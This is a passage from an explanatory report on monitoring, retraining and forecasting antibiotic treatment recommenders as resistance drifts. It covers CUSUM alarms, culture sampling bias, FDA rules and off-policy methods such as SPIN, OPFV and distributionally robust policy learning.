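CUSUM's performance also depends on the size of the change it is set to detect. If resistance rises only to 15%, the evidence from susceptible samples slightly outweighs that from resistant ones, so the total tends to fall. An alarm then requires a chance run of resistant samples and takes about 600 samples on average, which is more than two years at five a week. Gomon, Nelissen and Putter (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, warn that wrong settings can cause both false alarms and long delays, and propose a more flexible version, which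 they tested on a Dutch register of joint replacements. Regular retraining partly makes up for this weakness, because a small or gradual rise leaves a hospital time to adjust through yearly or monthly updates.

### Monitoring inputs or results

Some monitoring systems compare incoming patients or data with the training records, so they don't have to wait for results. *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (2024) applied CUSUM to the statistical distance between old and new recordings for a model that detects COVID-19 from sound. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to predict which of two episodes was more recent. If nothing has changed, it can be right only half the time. Each correct prediction raises a score and each wrong one lowers it, and the system gives an alarm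 when the score reaches 100. Thirteen correct predictions in a row would be enough. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, but the method doesn't guarantee how soon it will detect a real change.

Luo and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft and a robot, and argue that monitoring inputs can give a warning before performance falls. They compare the problem to a bolt that loosens slowly but holds until it drops out. In experiments by Vela and colleagues, however, changes in the data were a poor guide to when a model needed retraining, because some models stayed accurate while the data drifted and others failed when it had barely changed.

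For antibiotics, the hospital has to track susceptibility results or whether patients are cured, because monitoring the model's inputs alone can't reveal concept drift. Changes in the inputs can still be a useful early sign in some cases, such as when a nursing home starts sending many more patients.

Monitoring patients' results provides no new evidence about drugs the policy has stopped prescribing. Gerogiannis and colleagues address this with occasional "probing episodes", in which the system chooses actions at random to check whether anything has changed. That is acceptable in a simulation, but a hospital can't give a patient a random antibiotic. Laboratory testing is a partial substitute. It can show that a drug no one has prescribed for months has become effective again, but not how many patients the drug would cure or harm.

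### Infections that nobody cultures

Laboratories test only the infections that doctors culture. Doctors are more likely to send a sample if the patient is seriously ill or an earlier antibiotic has failed, and both groups tend to have more resistant bacteria. Suppose a hospital treats 200 complicated infections, 30% of them resistant, and 800 simple ones, 10% of them resistant. The true resistance rate is 14%. If doctors culture every complicated infection but only one in eight of the simple ones, the laboratory's figure will be about 23%. A policy that relied on this figure for simple infections would avoid a drug that still works for nine in ten of those patients.

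For an alarm, a constant bias is less harmful than a changing one, because CUSUM detects a rise in the measured rate, whether or not its level is correct. But if the same doctors begin to culture half of the simple infections, the measured rate drops to about 17% although the bacteria are the same. That drop could easily mask a real increase in resistance. A cut in testing would raise the measured rate and set off a false alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* deals with a related distortion, in which treatment hides what would otherwise have happened to patients. It shows that a monitor can ignore this distortion if its size stays constant over time, or if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions.

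Hospitals can reduce the problem by keeping separate totals for simple and complicated infections, or by taking cultures from a small random sample of patients who would not normally need them. The random sample costs money and produces few results per week, so it improves the estimate of the resistance rate more than it speeds up the alarm.

### What to do after an alarm

The hospital should decide how to respond before the first alarm. The narrowest option is to suspend the drug that triggered the alarm and let the recommender choose among the others. This suits an alarm about one drug, and patients can benefit within hours. But many of them may then receive a broad-spectrum drug that doctors were trying to reserve, so a suspension needs an end date or a review.

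The hospital can also turn the recommender off and return to its guidelines. Staff know them well, and of the possible responses, this one is most like the safety methods that copy the baseline policy when evidence is limited. But the guidelines are based on the last antibiogram, so if a resistant strain has arrived since then, they may recommend the same failing drug.

The hospital can also refer cases to an infectious disease specialist, who may know about an outbreak in a neighbouring ward before it appears in the data. Specialists can't review every urinary infection, so this works best for the sickest patients and for finding out what caused an alarm. A new breakpoint or a contaminated batch of test material can look like a resistant strain. A reasonable sequence is to suspend the drug at once, have a specialist and the laboratory check the cause, and return to the guidelines only if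 several drugs are affected and the guidelines don't depend on those drugs.

Retraining after an alarm can be slow because few samples date from after the change. The change began roughly when the CUSUM total last stood at zero, and the records since then may amount to only about 75 samples. At a true resistance rate of 25%, an estimate from 75 samples has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to choose between drugs with similar resistance rates. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 470 samples, or nine weeks of collection at 50 a week and almost two years at five. The fallback may therefore have to stay in place much longer than the search for the problem took, and small hospitals would do better to pool their samples with others in the region.

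### Rules for updating medical AI

Retraining changes the product, and regulators may want to review the change. In the United States, manufacturers can submit a plan for future changes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their assessed effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original product, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it covers without a new submission. Other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

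The manufacturer of an antibiotic recommender could use such a plan to retrain every month on the latest 12 months of samples, test each version on the newest ones, and withhold any update that falls below a stated accuracy. A plan like this suits predictable maintenance but might not cover an emergency change to the set of drugs, which is a reason to include drug suspension in the plan from the start.

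The rules on monitoring are less settled. The FDA wrote in a January 2025 draft that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after a product is on the market (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The draft is not yet final. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency put it on its priority list for fiscal year 2027, published on October 1, 2026.

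The FDA's *Request for Public Comment* acknowledged that tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions, and asked how to detect and manage drift. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the request set no proposed or final expectations. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, some companies argue that existing requirements for handling complaints and feedback are enough. That seems doubtful for resistance, because a doctor who sees an antibiotic fail in one patient has little reason to blame the software and file a complaint. The pattern appears only when someone counts the failures across many patients.

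In August 2026 the FDA went further for generative AI, which produces text or other content. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' reviews of sample cases. Most antibiotic recommenders are not generative, but the same exchange is central to the case for retraining and monitoring.

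Some recommenders may not come under these rules. US law exempts certain software that supports a doctor's decision from regulation as a medical device. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 and stopped considering whether the decision is urgent. This could matter for empirical treatment, which is often urgent. A hospital that uses exempt software, or builds its own, may have to organise the monitoring itself. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use.

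The European Union's AI Act includes a duty for providers of high-risk systems to monitor each system's performance throughout its life. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and as of December 2026 those duties do not yet apply.

### Can retraining keep up?

Retraining uses evidence from patients who have already had their treatment, so it always lags behind the bacteria. An alarm has the same limitation, since it needs a number of failures before it can go off. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For any learning system that faces sudden changes at unknown times, there is a worst case in which its total loss, compared with always using the best policy, is at least proportional to:

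$$\sqrt{S A H^3 N T}$$

*S* is the number of patient states, *A* the number of treatments, *H* the number of decisions in an episode, *N* the number of changes and *T* the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of changes doubles this minimum. Methods with good theoretical guarantees can do far worse in practice. For example, Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated that the detector in MASTER, previously the leading method of its kind, would need more than 10<sup>19</sup> episodes before it could raise an alarm.

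Supporters of retraining accept the lag but argue that it can be short enough to avoid most of the harm. The example of drugs A and B supports them. A's failure rate was 13% in the old records but 30% in year six, which led to 80 more failures than B would have. If the hospital had applied CUSUM to its patients' outcomes, with these two rates and a threshold of 6.9, the alarm would have come after about 70 patients, or four and a half weeks. Even with another two weeks to learn whether each patient had recovered, switching back to B would have limited the extra failures to about ten.

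Supporters of frequent retraining also point out that doctors who rely on a yearly antibiogram face the same lag, so a monitored recommender could be out of date and still be safer than current practice. The comparison is fair as long as the hospital maintains the monitoring. If monitoring stops after the first year, the recommender can be worse than a doctor, because it gives every patient the same outdated advice, whereas doctors differ in their habits and may notice that a drug has stopped working.

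The figure of ten failures also holds only if the hospital learns every patient's outcome and B still works when the hospital returns to it. If the hospital learned the outcome for only one patient in five, the alarm would take about 23 weeks and the extra failures would approach 40. The harm from a failure also depends on the type of infection. A woman whose bladder infection does not respond to the first drug will usually recover after a second, but a patient with sepsis may die before the laboratory reports that the first drug was the wrong one.

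## The case for forecasting how each treatment rule will perform

Forecasting is meant to remove the lag in retraining by directly estimating results for the next patients. Supporters argue that if a treatment rule's results have worsened every year, the hospital should expect them to worsen again, and that any safety guarantee should apply to those future results.

To forecast how a treatment rule will perform, the hospital first estimates how the rule would have done in each past period, usually by importance sampling, and then extends the trend in those estimates into the future. The hospital doesn't need a model of how resistance spreads, because it tracks only one number over time, such as the rule's cure rate.

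### From averages to trends

The idea came from online marketing. In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) studied policies that choose which promotion to show each visitor to a company's website. At one company, orders per visit rose substantially over three years, so averaging past results gave predictions that were too low.

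Thomas and colleagues replaced the average with ARIMA, a standard family of models that forecast the next value in a series from recent values and recent errors. They predicted each result using only the results before it. ARIMA's typical error was about half that of the plain average at the company with the most change, about 14% smaller at a company with mild change, and no smaller at one with little change. On a simulated car that loses acceleration as it wears out, the error fell from 68 to 17 points. The marketing outcomes were noisy, so the company figures are better for comparing the two methods than for judging how accurate either one is.

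### Forecasting drugs A and B

In the earlier example, A cured 95%, 92%, 88%, 83% and 77% of patients over five years, while B always cured 80%. The best-fitting straight line through A's rates falls by 4.5 points a year and reaches 73.5% in year six. B's line stays at 80%, so the hospital rejects A. That is the right decision, although the forecast is above A's true rate of 70% because A's decline is speeding up. A quadratic curve, which allows for this, predicts exactly 70%.

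| Method | A's predicted cure rate in year six | A's predicted lead over B | Standard error of the lead | Chance of wrongly preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five years | 87% | +7 points | 1.2 points | Almost 100% |
| Year five only | 77% | −3 points | 2.9 points | 15% |
| Straight line | 73.5% | −6.5 points | 2.9 points | 1% |
| Quadratic curve | 70% | −10 points | 6.0 points | 5% |

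The line is no more precise than the records from year five alone, but it leads to the wrong choice much less often because it estimates that A trails by more. The quadratic is right on average but does worse than the line because its standard error is twice as large. A hospital with only a few years of records may therefore do better with a trend that is slightly too simple.

The forecast is a weighted sum of the yearly cure rates:

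$$-0.4(95)-0.1(92)+0.2(88)+0.5(83)+0.8(77)=73.5$$

The first two weights are negative. A higher cure rate in year one therefore lowers the forecast for year six, because it means a steeper decline. Sliding windows and down-weighting can reduce an old record's influence to zero but can't make it negative, so they can't continue a trend past the latest records.

However, a straight line is only a local approximation. A's line gives an impossible cure rate of 100.5% when extended back to the year before the records begin.

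### Searching for the policy with the best forecast

A hospital usually has many policies to choose from, not just two drugs. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) introduced Prognosticator, an algorithm that searches for the policy with the best forecast. It estimates how a policy would have performed in each past episode and fits a curve to those estimates to predict future performance. It then adjusts the policy to improve the prediction, and repeats the process. It can therefore choose a policy with poor but improving results over one with good but worsening results.

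Prognosticator can also optimize for average performance over the whole period until the next update, which matters for a hospital that updates every two years. A's straight line gives 73.5% in year six and 69% in year seven, so the relevant forecast is their average, about 71%.

Importance sampling makes the individual estimates very noisy. If the new policy always gives A, the standard formula assigns a weighted outcome of zero to every patient who received B, the same as to a patient whom A failed to cure. A second version of Prognosticator instead uses the importance weights when fitting the curve, so patients who received B don't affect the fit. This adds some bias but greatly reduces the noise.

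The researchers compared both versions of Prognosticator with a method that kept adjusting to the newest data and one that gave all past data equal weight. They used three simulations: a recommender system whose user has changing tastes, a moving target, and insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. In the first two, the alternatives got worse quickly as change sped up, and both versions of Prognosticator held up better. In the diabetes simulation, the first version did about as well as giving all data equal weight, and only the less noisy version did well at every speed of change. Each method's results came from the best of 2,000 combinations of settings, which a hospital could not try on its patients.

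Prognosticator also rewards policies for keeping some randomness, so that new outcomes keep coming in for every treatment. Too large a reward slowed adaptation, and too small a reward made later estimates noisy. Like random probing, this randomness is hard to justify in a hospital unless doctors consider the options about equally good.

### A safety test for a future episode

Prognosticator offers no safety guarantee. Later in 2020, Chandak and colleagues added one in a method called SPIN, short for Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary settings. Its goal is:

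$$\Pr\big(V_{k+\delta}(\text{alg}(D)) \ge V_{k+\delta}(\pi_0)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Here *k* is the latest past episode, δ is the number of episodes ahead, and α is the accepted risk of choosing a worse policy, which was written as δ in the formula for the 2015 test. If *k* is patient 4,000 and δ is 100, the guarantee applies to patient 4,100. When a policy will stay in use for some time, SPIN can apply the test to the policy's average performance over that period.

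The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the past episodes into a training set and a test set.
2. For any policy under consideration, use importance sampling to estimate how it would have performed in each episode.
3. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to the future episode.
4. Use the *wild bootstrap*, explained below, to put a lower and an upper bound on the forecast.
5. Search the training set for the policy with the highest lower bound.
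6. On the test set, compute a lower bound for this candidate and an upper bound for the baseline policy. Adopt the candidate only if its lower bound is higher than the baseline's upper bound.

The hospital then uses the chosen policy, adds the new episodes to its records and starts again. The split has the same purpose as in the 2015 test.

The curve in step 3 depends only on time:

$$V_i(\pi)=w_0+w_1\phi_1(i)+\dots+w_d\phi_d(i)$$

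The functions φ are features of time, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights *w*. With only the constant *w*<sub>0</sub>, the curve is a horizontal line, as in a stationary test. Chandak and colleagues used sine and cosine waves of different lengths, which can combine into many smooth shapes. But waves repeat, so a forecast built only from them eventually returns to earlier values, which suits a seasonal illness better than a drug that is permanently losing its effect.

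In step 6, each bound has an error rate of α/2, so the two together have an error rate of at most α. This makes the test cautious, always in the baseline's favour. In the example, 97.5% bounds around the straight lines give a lower bound of 69.6% for A and an upper bound of 84.1% for B, so if B is the baseline, the hospital correctly keeps it. But if the hospital already gives everyone A and is considering a switch to B, B's lower bound is 75.9% and A's upper bound is 77.4%. B fails the test, and the hospital stays with A, which is about to become 10 points worse. The hospital would have switched if it had used a single test of the difference between the two forecasts.

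### The wild bootstrap

Putting bounds on a forecast is difficult because we have only one history to learn from. The ordinary bootstrap creates many artificial data sets by drawing records at random, with repetition, and measures how much the result varies between them. It works poorly here because the order of the records matters and some estimates are much noisier than others. The wild bootstrap keeps every estimate at its own point in time and changes only its distance from the fitted curve.

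A's straight line passes through 96%, 91.5%, 87%, 82.5% and 78%. The actual rates differ from it by −1, +0.5, +1, +0.5 and −1 points. For each year, the procedure flips a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of the difference. If it reverses the first, fourth and fifth, adding the differences back to the line gives an artificial history of 97%, 92%, 88%, 82% and 79%. A new line through these points predicts 73.8% for year six. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast could vary because of noise around the trend. SPIN works with individual episodes instead of years, and the researchers used 500 artificial histories for each safety test. The test also accounts for the estimated standard error in each history, which makes the bounds more accurate.

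Five yearly rates allow only 32 combinations of coin flips, and their forecasts range from 71.8% to 75.2%, all above the true rate of 70%. The coin flips reproduce scatter around the line, but they can't reveal that the line has the wrong shape. The differences do suggest this, because they are negative at both ends and positive in the middle, as they would be if the decline were speeding up. Chandak and colleagues recommend checking how well the curve fits before relying on it, but with five points this pattern could easily be chance.

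SPIN's guarantee is also weaker than that of the 2015 test with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any number of episodes if its assumptions are met. SPIN's bounds reach their stated confidence only as the number of episodes grows without limit. SPIN also reuses its test data in later rounds, so successive tests are not fully independent.

### What SPIN assumes and how it performed

SPIN and Prognosticator both require that every policy's performance change smoothly and that past treatments not cause the change. A new resistant strain can break the first condition, and heavy use of one drug can break the second. Limiting how much conditions can shift between episodes is not enough to ensure smooth change, because performance can still swing very widely.

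The researchers tested SPIN on a simulated recommender and on simulated insulin dosing. In the recommender, the user's interest in each product rose and fell in a seasonal cycle. In the diabetes simulation, each episode was one day for a virtual patient whose response to insulin moved back and forth between two settings. The baseline was close to the best policy at the start, like a doctor's initial prescription. The researchers accepted a 5% rate of choosing a policy that would do worse than the baseline.

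For the recommender, SPIN with an even split between training and test data compared as follows with a test that assumes stationarity:

| Speed of change | Failures when assuming stationarity | SPIN's failures | Gain over baseline when assuming stationarity | SPIN's gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
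| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded the 5% target at the two higher speeds, but it was much lower than the other test's. SPIN also gained at least twice as much over the baseline as the other test whenever conditions were changing. When nothing changed, it lost about a quarter of the possible gain. In the diabetes simulation, the two methods gained about the same, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%. This is encouraging because performance there did not follow the kind of curve SPIN assumes. Chandak and colleagues averaged these results over 1,000 combinations of settings per method, so the results don't depend on a lucky choice of settings.

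Forecasting without a safety test did far worse. In the recommender, a version of SPIN that adopted the policy with the best forecast failed in 37.6%, 40.2% and 38.6% of cases at the three speeds of change, and in 9.4% when nothing changed. A search through many policies will find some whose past results rose by chance, and a forecast that extends the rise will overestimate how well they perform. A hospital that uses forecasts to choose policies therefore needs strict bounds even more than one that uses averages.

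### Why slow drift was more dangerous

The test that assumed stationarity failed most often when conditions changed most slowly. It estimates uncertainty from how much past results vary. Rapid change made the results vary widely, so the bounds were far apart and the test usually kept the baseline. But when change was slow, the results looked consistent, and the test was more likely to adopt a policy whose advantage was about to disappear.

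This is a reason for hospitals not to dismiss gradual drift, such as resistance that rises by a point or two a year. But the failure rate measures only how often a policy does worse than the baseline, so a policy that is half a percentage point below it counts the same as one that is 20 points below.

Fast drift may also be more harmful for antibiotics than it was in the simulation. If the outcome is either cured or not cured, the variation in the pooled records depends on the average cure rate, not on how that rate changed over time. A's rapid decline therefore did not widen the bounds in the earlier example. Faster change would make such a test more cautious only if it also made individual outcomes more variable, as it did in the recommender.

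### Using records from the same season

Some changes repeat. If influenza fills a hospital with viral chest infections every winter, last winter's records may be a better guide to this winter than last summer's, even though they are older. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, built a method around this idea. OPFV, their Off-Policy Estimator for the Future Value, gives extra weight to past records that share a feature of time with the target date, such as the month or the day of the week:

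$$\hat V_{t'}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[\phi(t_i)=\phi(t')]}{p(\phi(t'))}\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i,t')}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i,t_i)}\big(r_i-\hat f(s_i,t_i,a_i)\big)+\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i,t')\,\hat f(s_i,t',a)\right]$$

The target date is *t*′, and *t<sub>i</sub>* is the date of episode *i*. The function φ gives the time feature, here the season. The first fraction is zero for records from outside the target date's season. For records from that season, it is one divided by the season's share of all records, or 4 if each of the four seasons has the same number of records. The second fraction is the usual importance weight. The function *f̂* is a separate model that predicts the outcome from the patient's state, the date and the treatment. OPFV starts with this model's predictions for the target date and corrects them using the model's errors on records from the same season.

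Suppose a drug cures 90% of patients every summer and 70% every winter. An average over the year gives 80%, which is wrong in both seasons. OPFV predicts 70% for next winter from past winter records, even if *f̂* is a poor model.

The estimate is unbiased if *f̂* correctly predicts the *difference* between the target date and past dates with the same time feature. If every winter is alike, that difference is zero, and almost any model that ignores the year meets this condition. The target date's time feature must also appear in the records, and the usual requirements of importance sampling still apply. A finer feature, such as the week instead of the season, usually reduces bias but increases noise because fewer records match. Shimizu and colleagues choose between candidate features by estimating both effects from the data.

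This scheme doesn't suit resistance that rises year after year. The calendar year can't serve as the time feature, because no past record comes from next year. If the season were the feature, all five past winters would count equally, and A's estimated cure rate would again be about 87%. Only *f̂* could correct this, by predicting the decline. In their synthetic tests, the researchers used a random forest for *f̂*. This model predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar past records, so it can't continue a decline below the levels on record. At best it would lower A's estimate to about 77%, the rate in year five, which is no better than a one-year window.

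In those tests, OPFV used one year of data to predict the next. The same eight seasons repeated each year, with some further change within them. OPFV's estimates followed the true values closely, while Prognosticator's were far off in some seasons. But when the season explained a fifth or less of the outcome, all the methods performed about equally well.

The researchers also used real records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They trained policies on about a month of data and estimated how much of each recommended video users would have watched in the following month. A version of OPFV for learning policies scored 1.67 on average, compared with 1.48 for the best method that assumes stationarity and 1.39 for Prognosticator. Scores varied considerably between the ten runs (the standard deviations were 0.63, 0.31 and 0.59 respectively), which makes OPFV's advantage less certain. A policy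 can learn weekday and weekend differences from a month of data, but a month is far too short to learn how a drug loses its effect over several years.

Shimizu and colleagues list Prognosticator as suitable for abrupt change but not for smooth change. Chandak and colleagues describe it as suitable for smooth change and explicitly rule out jumps. Their description is the better guide, because the method extends a smooth curve. Shimizu and colleagues describe OPFV as suitable for both kinds of change. It can handle a sudden shift that happens every January, but not a resistant strain that first arrives after the records end, because no past season contains that strain.

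### Forecasting errors in the measurements

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORL, a method that forecasts shifts in measurements rather than how each treatment rule will perform. For example, a glucose meter might read 10 units too high until someone recalibrates it. The patient would respond to insulin as before, but a policy that relies on the meter's readings would give the wrong dose.

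FORL assumes that each measurement equals the true value plus an unknown offset that the treatments don't affect. The offset usually stays fixed during an episode and changes between episodes. A general-purpose forecasting model predicts the next offsets from earlier ones. A second model generates candidate true states that fit what has happened so far in the episode. For instance, if a robot in a maze moves three steps north and hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. FORL then picks the forecast that best matches one of these candidates.

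Ada and colleagues tested FORL on simulated mazes, walking robots and robot arms, with offsets taken from real time series. In a medium-sized maze, FORL averaged 74.1, compared with 37.2 for a policy that used only the forecasts and 10.0 for one without any correction. Much of the benefit thus came from evidence gathered during the episode. In a kitchen task, the three averages were 21.3, 18.1 and 13.8, respectively.

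Empirical treatment often involves only one decision, so there would be little such evidence to gather. More importantly, FORL addresses faulty measurements, whereas with resistance the hospital may measure everything about the patient correctly and the drug no longer works. A revised breakpoint is closer to a measurement error, because the laboratory's classification changes while the bacteria don't. But the revision moves a threshold rather than adding a constant to each measurement. FORL's results are therefore good evidence that forecasting can correct faulty inputs, but little evidence that it can predict resistance.

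### How well forecasting would suit antibiotics

The case for forecasting is strongest when resistance rises steadily over many years and the hospital has enough patients to see the trend. Even then, noise in the forecasts can lead the hospital to keep a worse drug. In the earlier example, the bacteria don't change, and a new drug cures 85% of patients every year while the old one cures 80%. A test on five-year averages almost always approves the new drug. A test on the difference between two straight-line forecasts would approve it only about 55% of the time. That rate drops to about 16% with SPIN's separate bounds and to about 8% with ordinary importance sampling.

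Susceptibility results can reduce this problem. If the laboratory tests every sample against every drug, as in Boston, the hospital can forecast each drug's resistance rate without importance sampling. It still needs importance sampling to forecast recovery or side effects.

For those outcomes, importance sampling needs the probability that each patient would receive each drug. Medical records don't contain this, so the hospital has to estimate it from past prescriptions. Chandak and colleagues warn that this can add bias and make SPIN fail more often. Errors that change over time are especially harmful because they create false trends. Suppose nitrofurantoin cured 80% of Boston's patients throughout, while the share of patients prescribed it rose from 15.9% to 34.5%. If an analyst assumed a constant prescribing probability of 25%, the estimated cure rate would rise from about 51% to an impossible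 110%, and a forecast would extend the increase. Even with the right probability for each period, doctors might begin giving the drug to sicker patients. If the records did not show how ill those patients were, the falling cure rate would look like growing resistance.

Sudden jumps can make a forecast too low or too high. Suppose a drug cures 90% of patients for two years, a new strain arrives, and the drug then cures 70% for the next three. The best-fitting line predicts 60% for year six, although the cure rate has stopped falling. The hospital might then switch to a drug that cures only 65%. If the strain instead arrives just after year five, the forecast stays at 90% and misses the drop. With an alarm such as CUSUM, the hospital could detect when to discard the old trend, but it would then have few records with which to fit a new one.

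A new policy can also cause active change. Treatment A became less effective while only half of the patients received it, so it may lose effectiveness faster if all of them do. OPEN, a later method by Chandak and colleagues, allows past actions to affect future conditions.

The papers that introduced the five methods tested them on marketing data, video recommendations and simulations, but not on antibiotic resistance. In many of the simulations, conditions changed in cycles, which gives little evidence about whether a resistance trend will continue, level off or reverse.

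Hospitals with several years of susceptibility results could easily check this, much as Thomas and colleagues did with marketing data, by forecasting each year from the years before it and comparing the forecast with what happened. For drug A, the actual cure rate in year five was 77%. A line through the first four years predicts 79.5%, repeating year four predicts 83%, and the four-year average predicts 89.5%. If the line also came closest for most real drugs and bacteria, hospitals would have a good reason to use it. If repeating the latest year did just as well, they could retrain on recent records and avoid the extra noise from fitting a line.

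## The case for preparing for the worst plausible change

A hospital that can't forecast which drugs will lose their effect may still be able to estimate how much effectiveness each drug could plausibly lose. Supporters of preparing for the worst would have the hospital treat those estimates as limits and choose the treatment policy that does best under the worst change within them. This method doesn't need a trend in the records, so it can cover a sudden jump in resistance that a forecast would miss, as long as the jump stays within the limits.

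*Distributionally robust policy learning* turns this idea into an optimization problem. The hospital defines a set *U* of possible futures around its recorded data and solves:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q\in U}\ V_Q(\pi)$$

Here *V<sub>Q</sub>*(π) is the expected outcome of policy π in future *Q*. The minimum is a policy's expected outcome in the future where it does worst, and the maximum is taken over policies to get the best of these worst outcomes. If the set contains only the recorded past, this is ordinary learning. A larger set protects against more kinds of change but lowers the result the hospital can count on.

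### How far drug A could fall

Over the five recorded years, drug A cured 87% of patients on average and drug B cured 80%. If B's cure rate stays the same, A is the better choice in the worst case only if its own rate could fall by less than 7 points. Allowing about 2 points for sampling error lowers that limit to 5. In year six A cured 70%, which is 17 points below its average, so the hospital would have rejected A if it had allowed for a fall that large.

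The hospital now only has to decide whether A's cure rate next year could be more than 5 points below its five-year average. A microbiologist can answer that without knowing any machine learning. In this case the table of yearly results is enough, because A was already 10 points below its average in year five. In less obvious cases, the microbiologist may know that a resistant strain is spreading in a neighbouring hospital, or that a single mutation can make the bacteria resistant to the drug.

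Microbiologists usually think in resistance rates, so the hospital has to convert the margin into a rise in resistance. If A cures 95% of susceptible infections and 45% of resistant ones (some of which clear up anyway), each 10-point rise in resistance lowers its cure rate by 5 points. A would then keep its lead through a rise of about 10 points above the average resistance rate in the records, roughly nine times Boston's rise in ciprofloxacin resistance.

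The best response can also be to use both drugs. Suppose either drug's cure rate could fall by 17 points, but not both at once. Giving everyone A could then cure as few as 70% of patients, and giving everyone B as few as 63%. Giving each drug to half the patients would cure 75% whichever rate fell. If the possible fall were less than 7 points, which is A's lead over B, giving everyone A would still be best. The max-min objective therefore penalizes relying on one drug, but this changes the best choice only when that drug's lead is smaller than the possible fall.

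*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Its policies can decline to choose a treatment and leave the decision to an expert or a safe default. During training, declining is scored as the average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus, so it scores higher than choosing either one when their results are close. The paper describes this as a hedge against small shifts in the data.

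### Measuring the size of the set

Real policies treat many kinds of patients, so a single cure rate can't describe every possible future. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, include every future whose *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the recorded data is at most a chosen radius ρ. For a cure rate that moves from *p* to *q*, this measure of difference is:

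$$D=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A fall in A's cure rate from 87% to 80% gives a divergence of about 0.019, and a fall from 87% to 70% gives about 0.099. In the worst future within a radius of 0.019, each of A's recorded failures counts about 1.54 times and each cure about 0.92 times.

Checking every future in the set one by one would be impossible. Blanchet and colleagues use a mathematical equivalence that reduces the task to a search over one number, α:

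$$\min_{Q\in U}V_Q(\pi)=\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\left\{-\alpha\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-Y/\alpha}\right]-\alpha\rho\right\}$$

*Y* is a patient's outcome under policy π, and the hospital can estimate the average on the right from its old records by importance sampling. Their main result is that the gap between the learned policy's worst-case performance and the best worst-case performance of any available policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of records. Quadrupling the records therefore halves the gap, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Because the comparison is with the best policy for the worst case, the learned policy can still fall well short of the best policy for the conditions that actually arise. They point out that more data would not eliminate that shortfall.

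When the only outcomes are cured and not cured, using a single radius for all drugs has a serious weakness, because the hospital ends up choosing the same drug as before. A policy's worst-case cure rate then depends only on its recorded cure rate, and the policy with the higher recorded rate always has the higher worst case. With a radius of 0.019, A's worst case is 80% and B's is about 72%. A wider radius lowers both but leaves A ahead.

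To get any protection in the example, the hospital must allow for A falling further than B, which requires knowledge of the particular drugs. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, let experts mark on a causal diagram which parts of the system may change, and then limit how far those parts can move. They warn that allowing for too wide a set of changes produces models that are too pessimistic for the conditions in which they are used. Their method covers changes in patient characteristics such as age, not changes in how patients respond, but the same approach would suit resistance.

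### When only the response to treatment changes

Blanchet and colleagues assume that the hospital knows how likely its doctors were to give each treatment, which medical records seldom show. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022) remove this requirement in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. A *doubly robust* method combines estimates of these probabilities with a model of the outcomes, so that errors in one do less damage if the other is accurate. Their method keeps the 1/√*n* rate even when the hospital estimates the probabilities with flexible models that need many records to become accurate, provided that the product of the two models' errors shrinks fast enough. The method makes better use of old records but doesn't help choose the radius.

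Both methods allow the mix of patients and their response to treatment to change together. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* that this is needlessly cautious. A hospital can observe a change in its mix of patients and correct for it directly, but it can't measure a future change in how patients respond. Their method therefore holds the mix of patients fixed and applies the worst case only to the response. It also achieves the 1/√*n* rate, and they prove that no method can do better in general.

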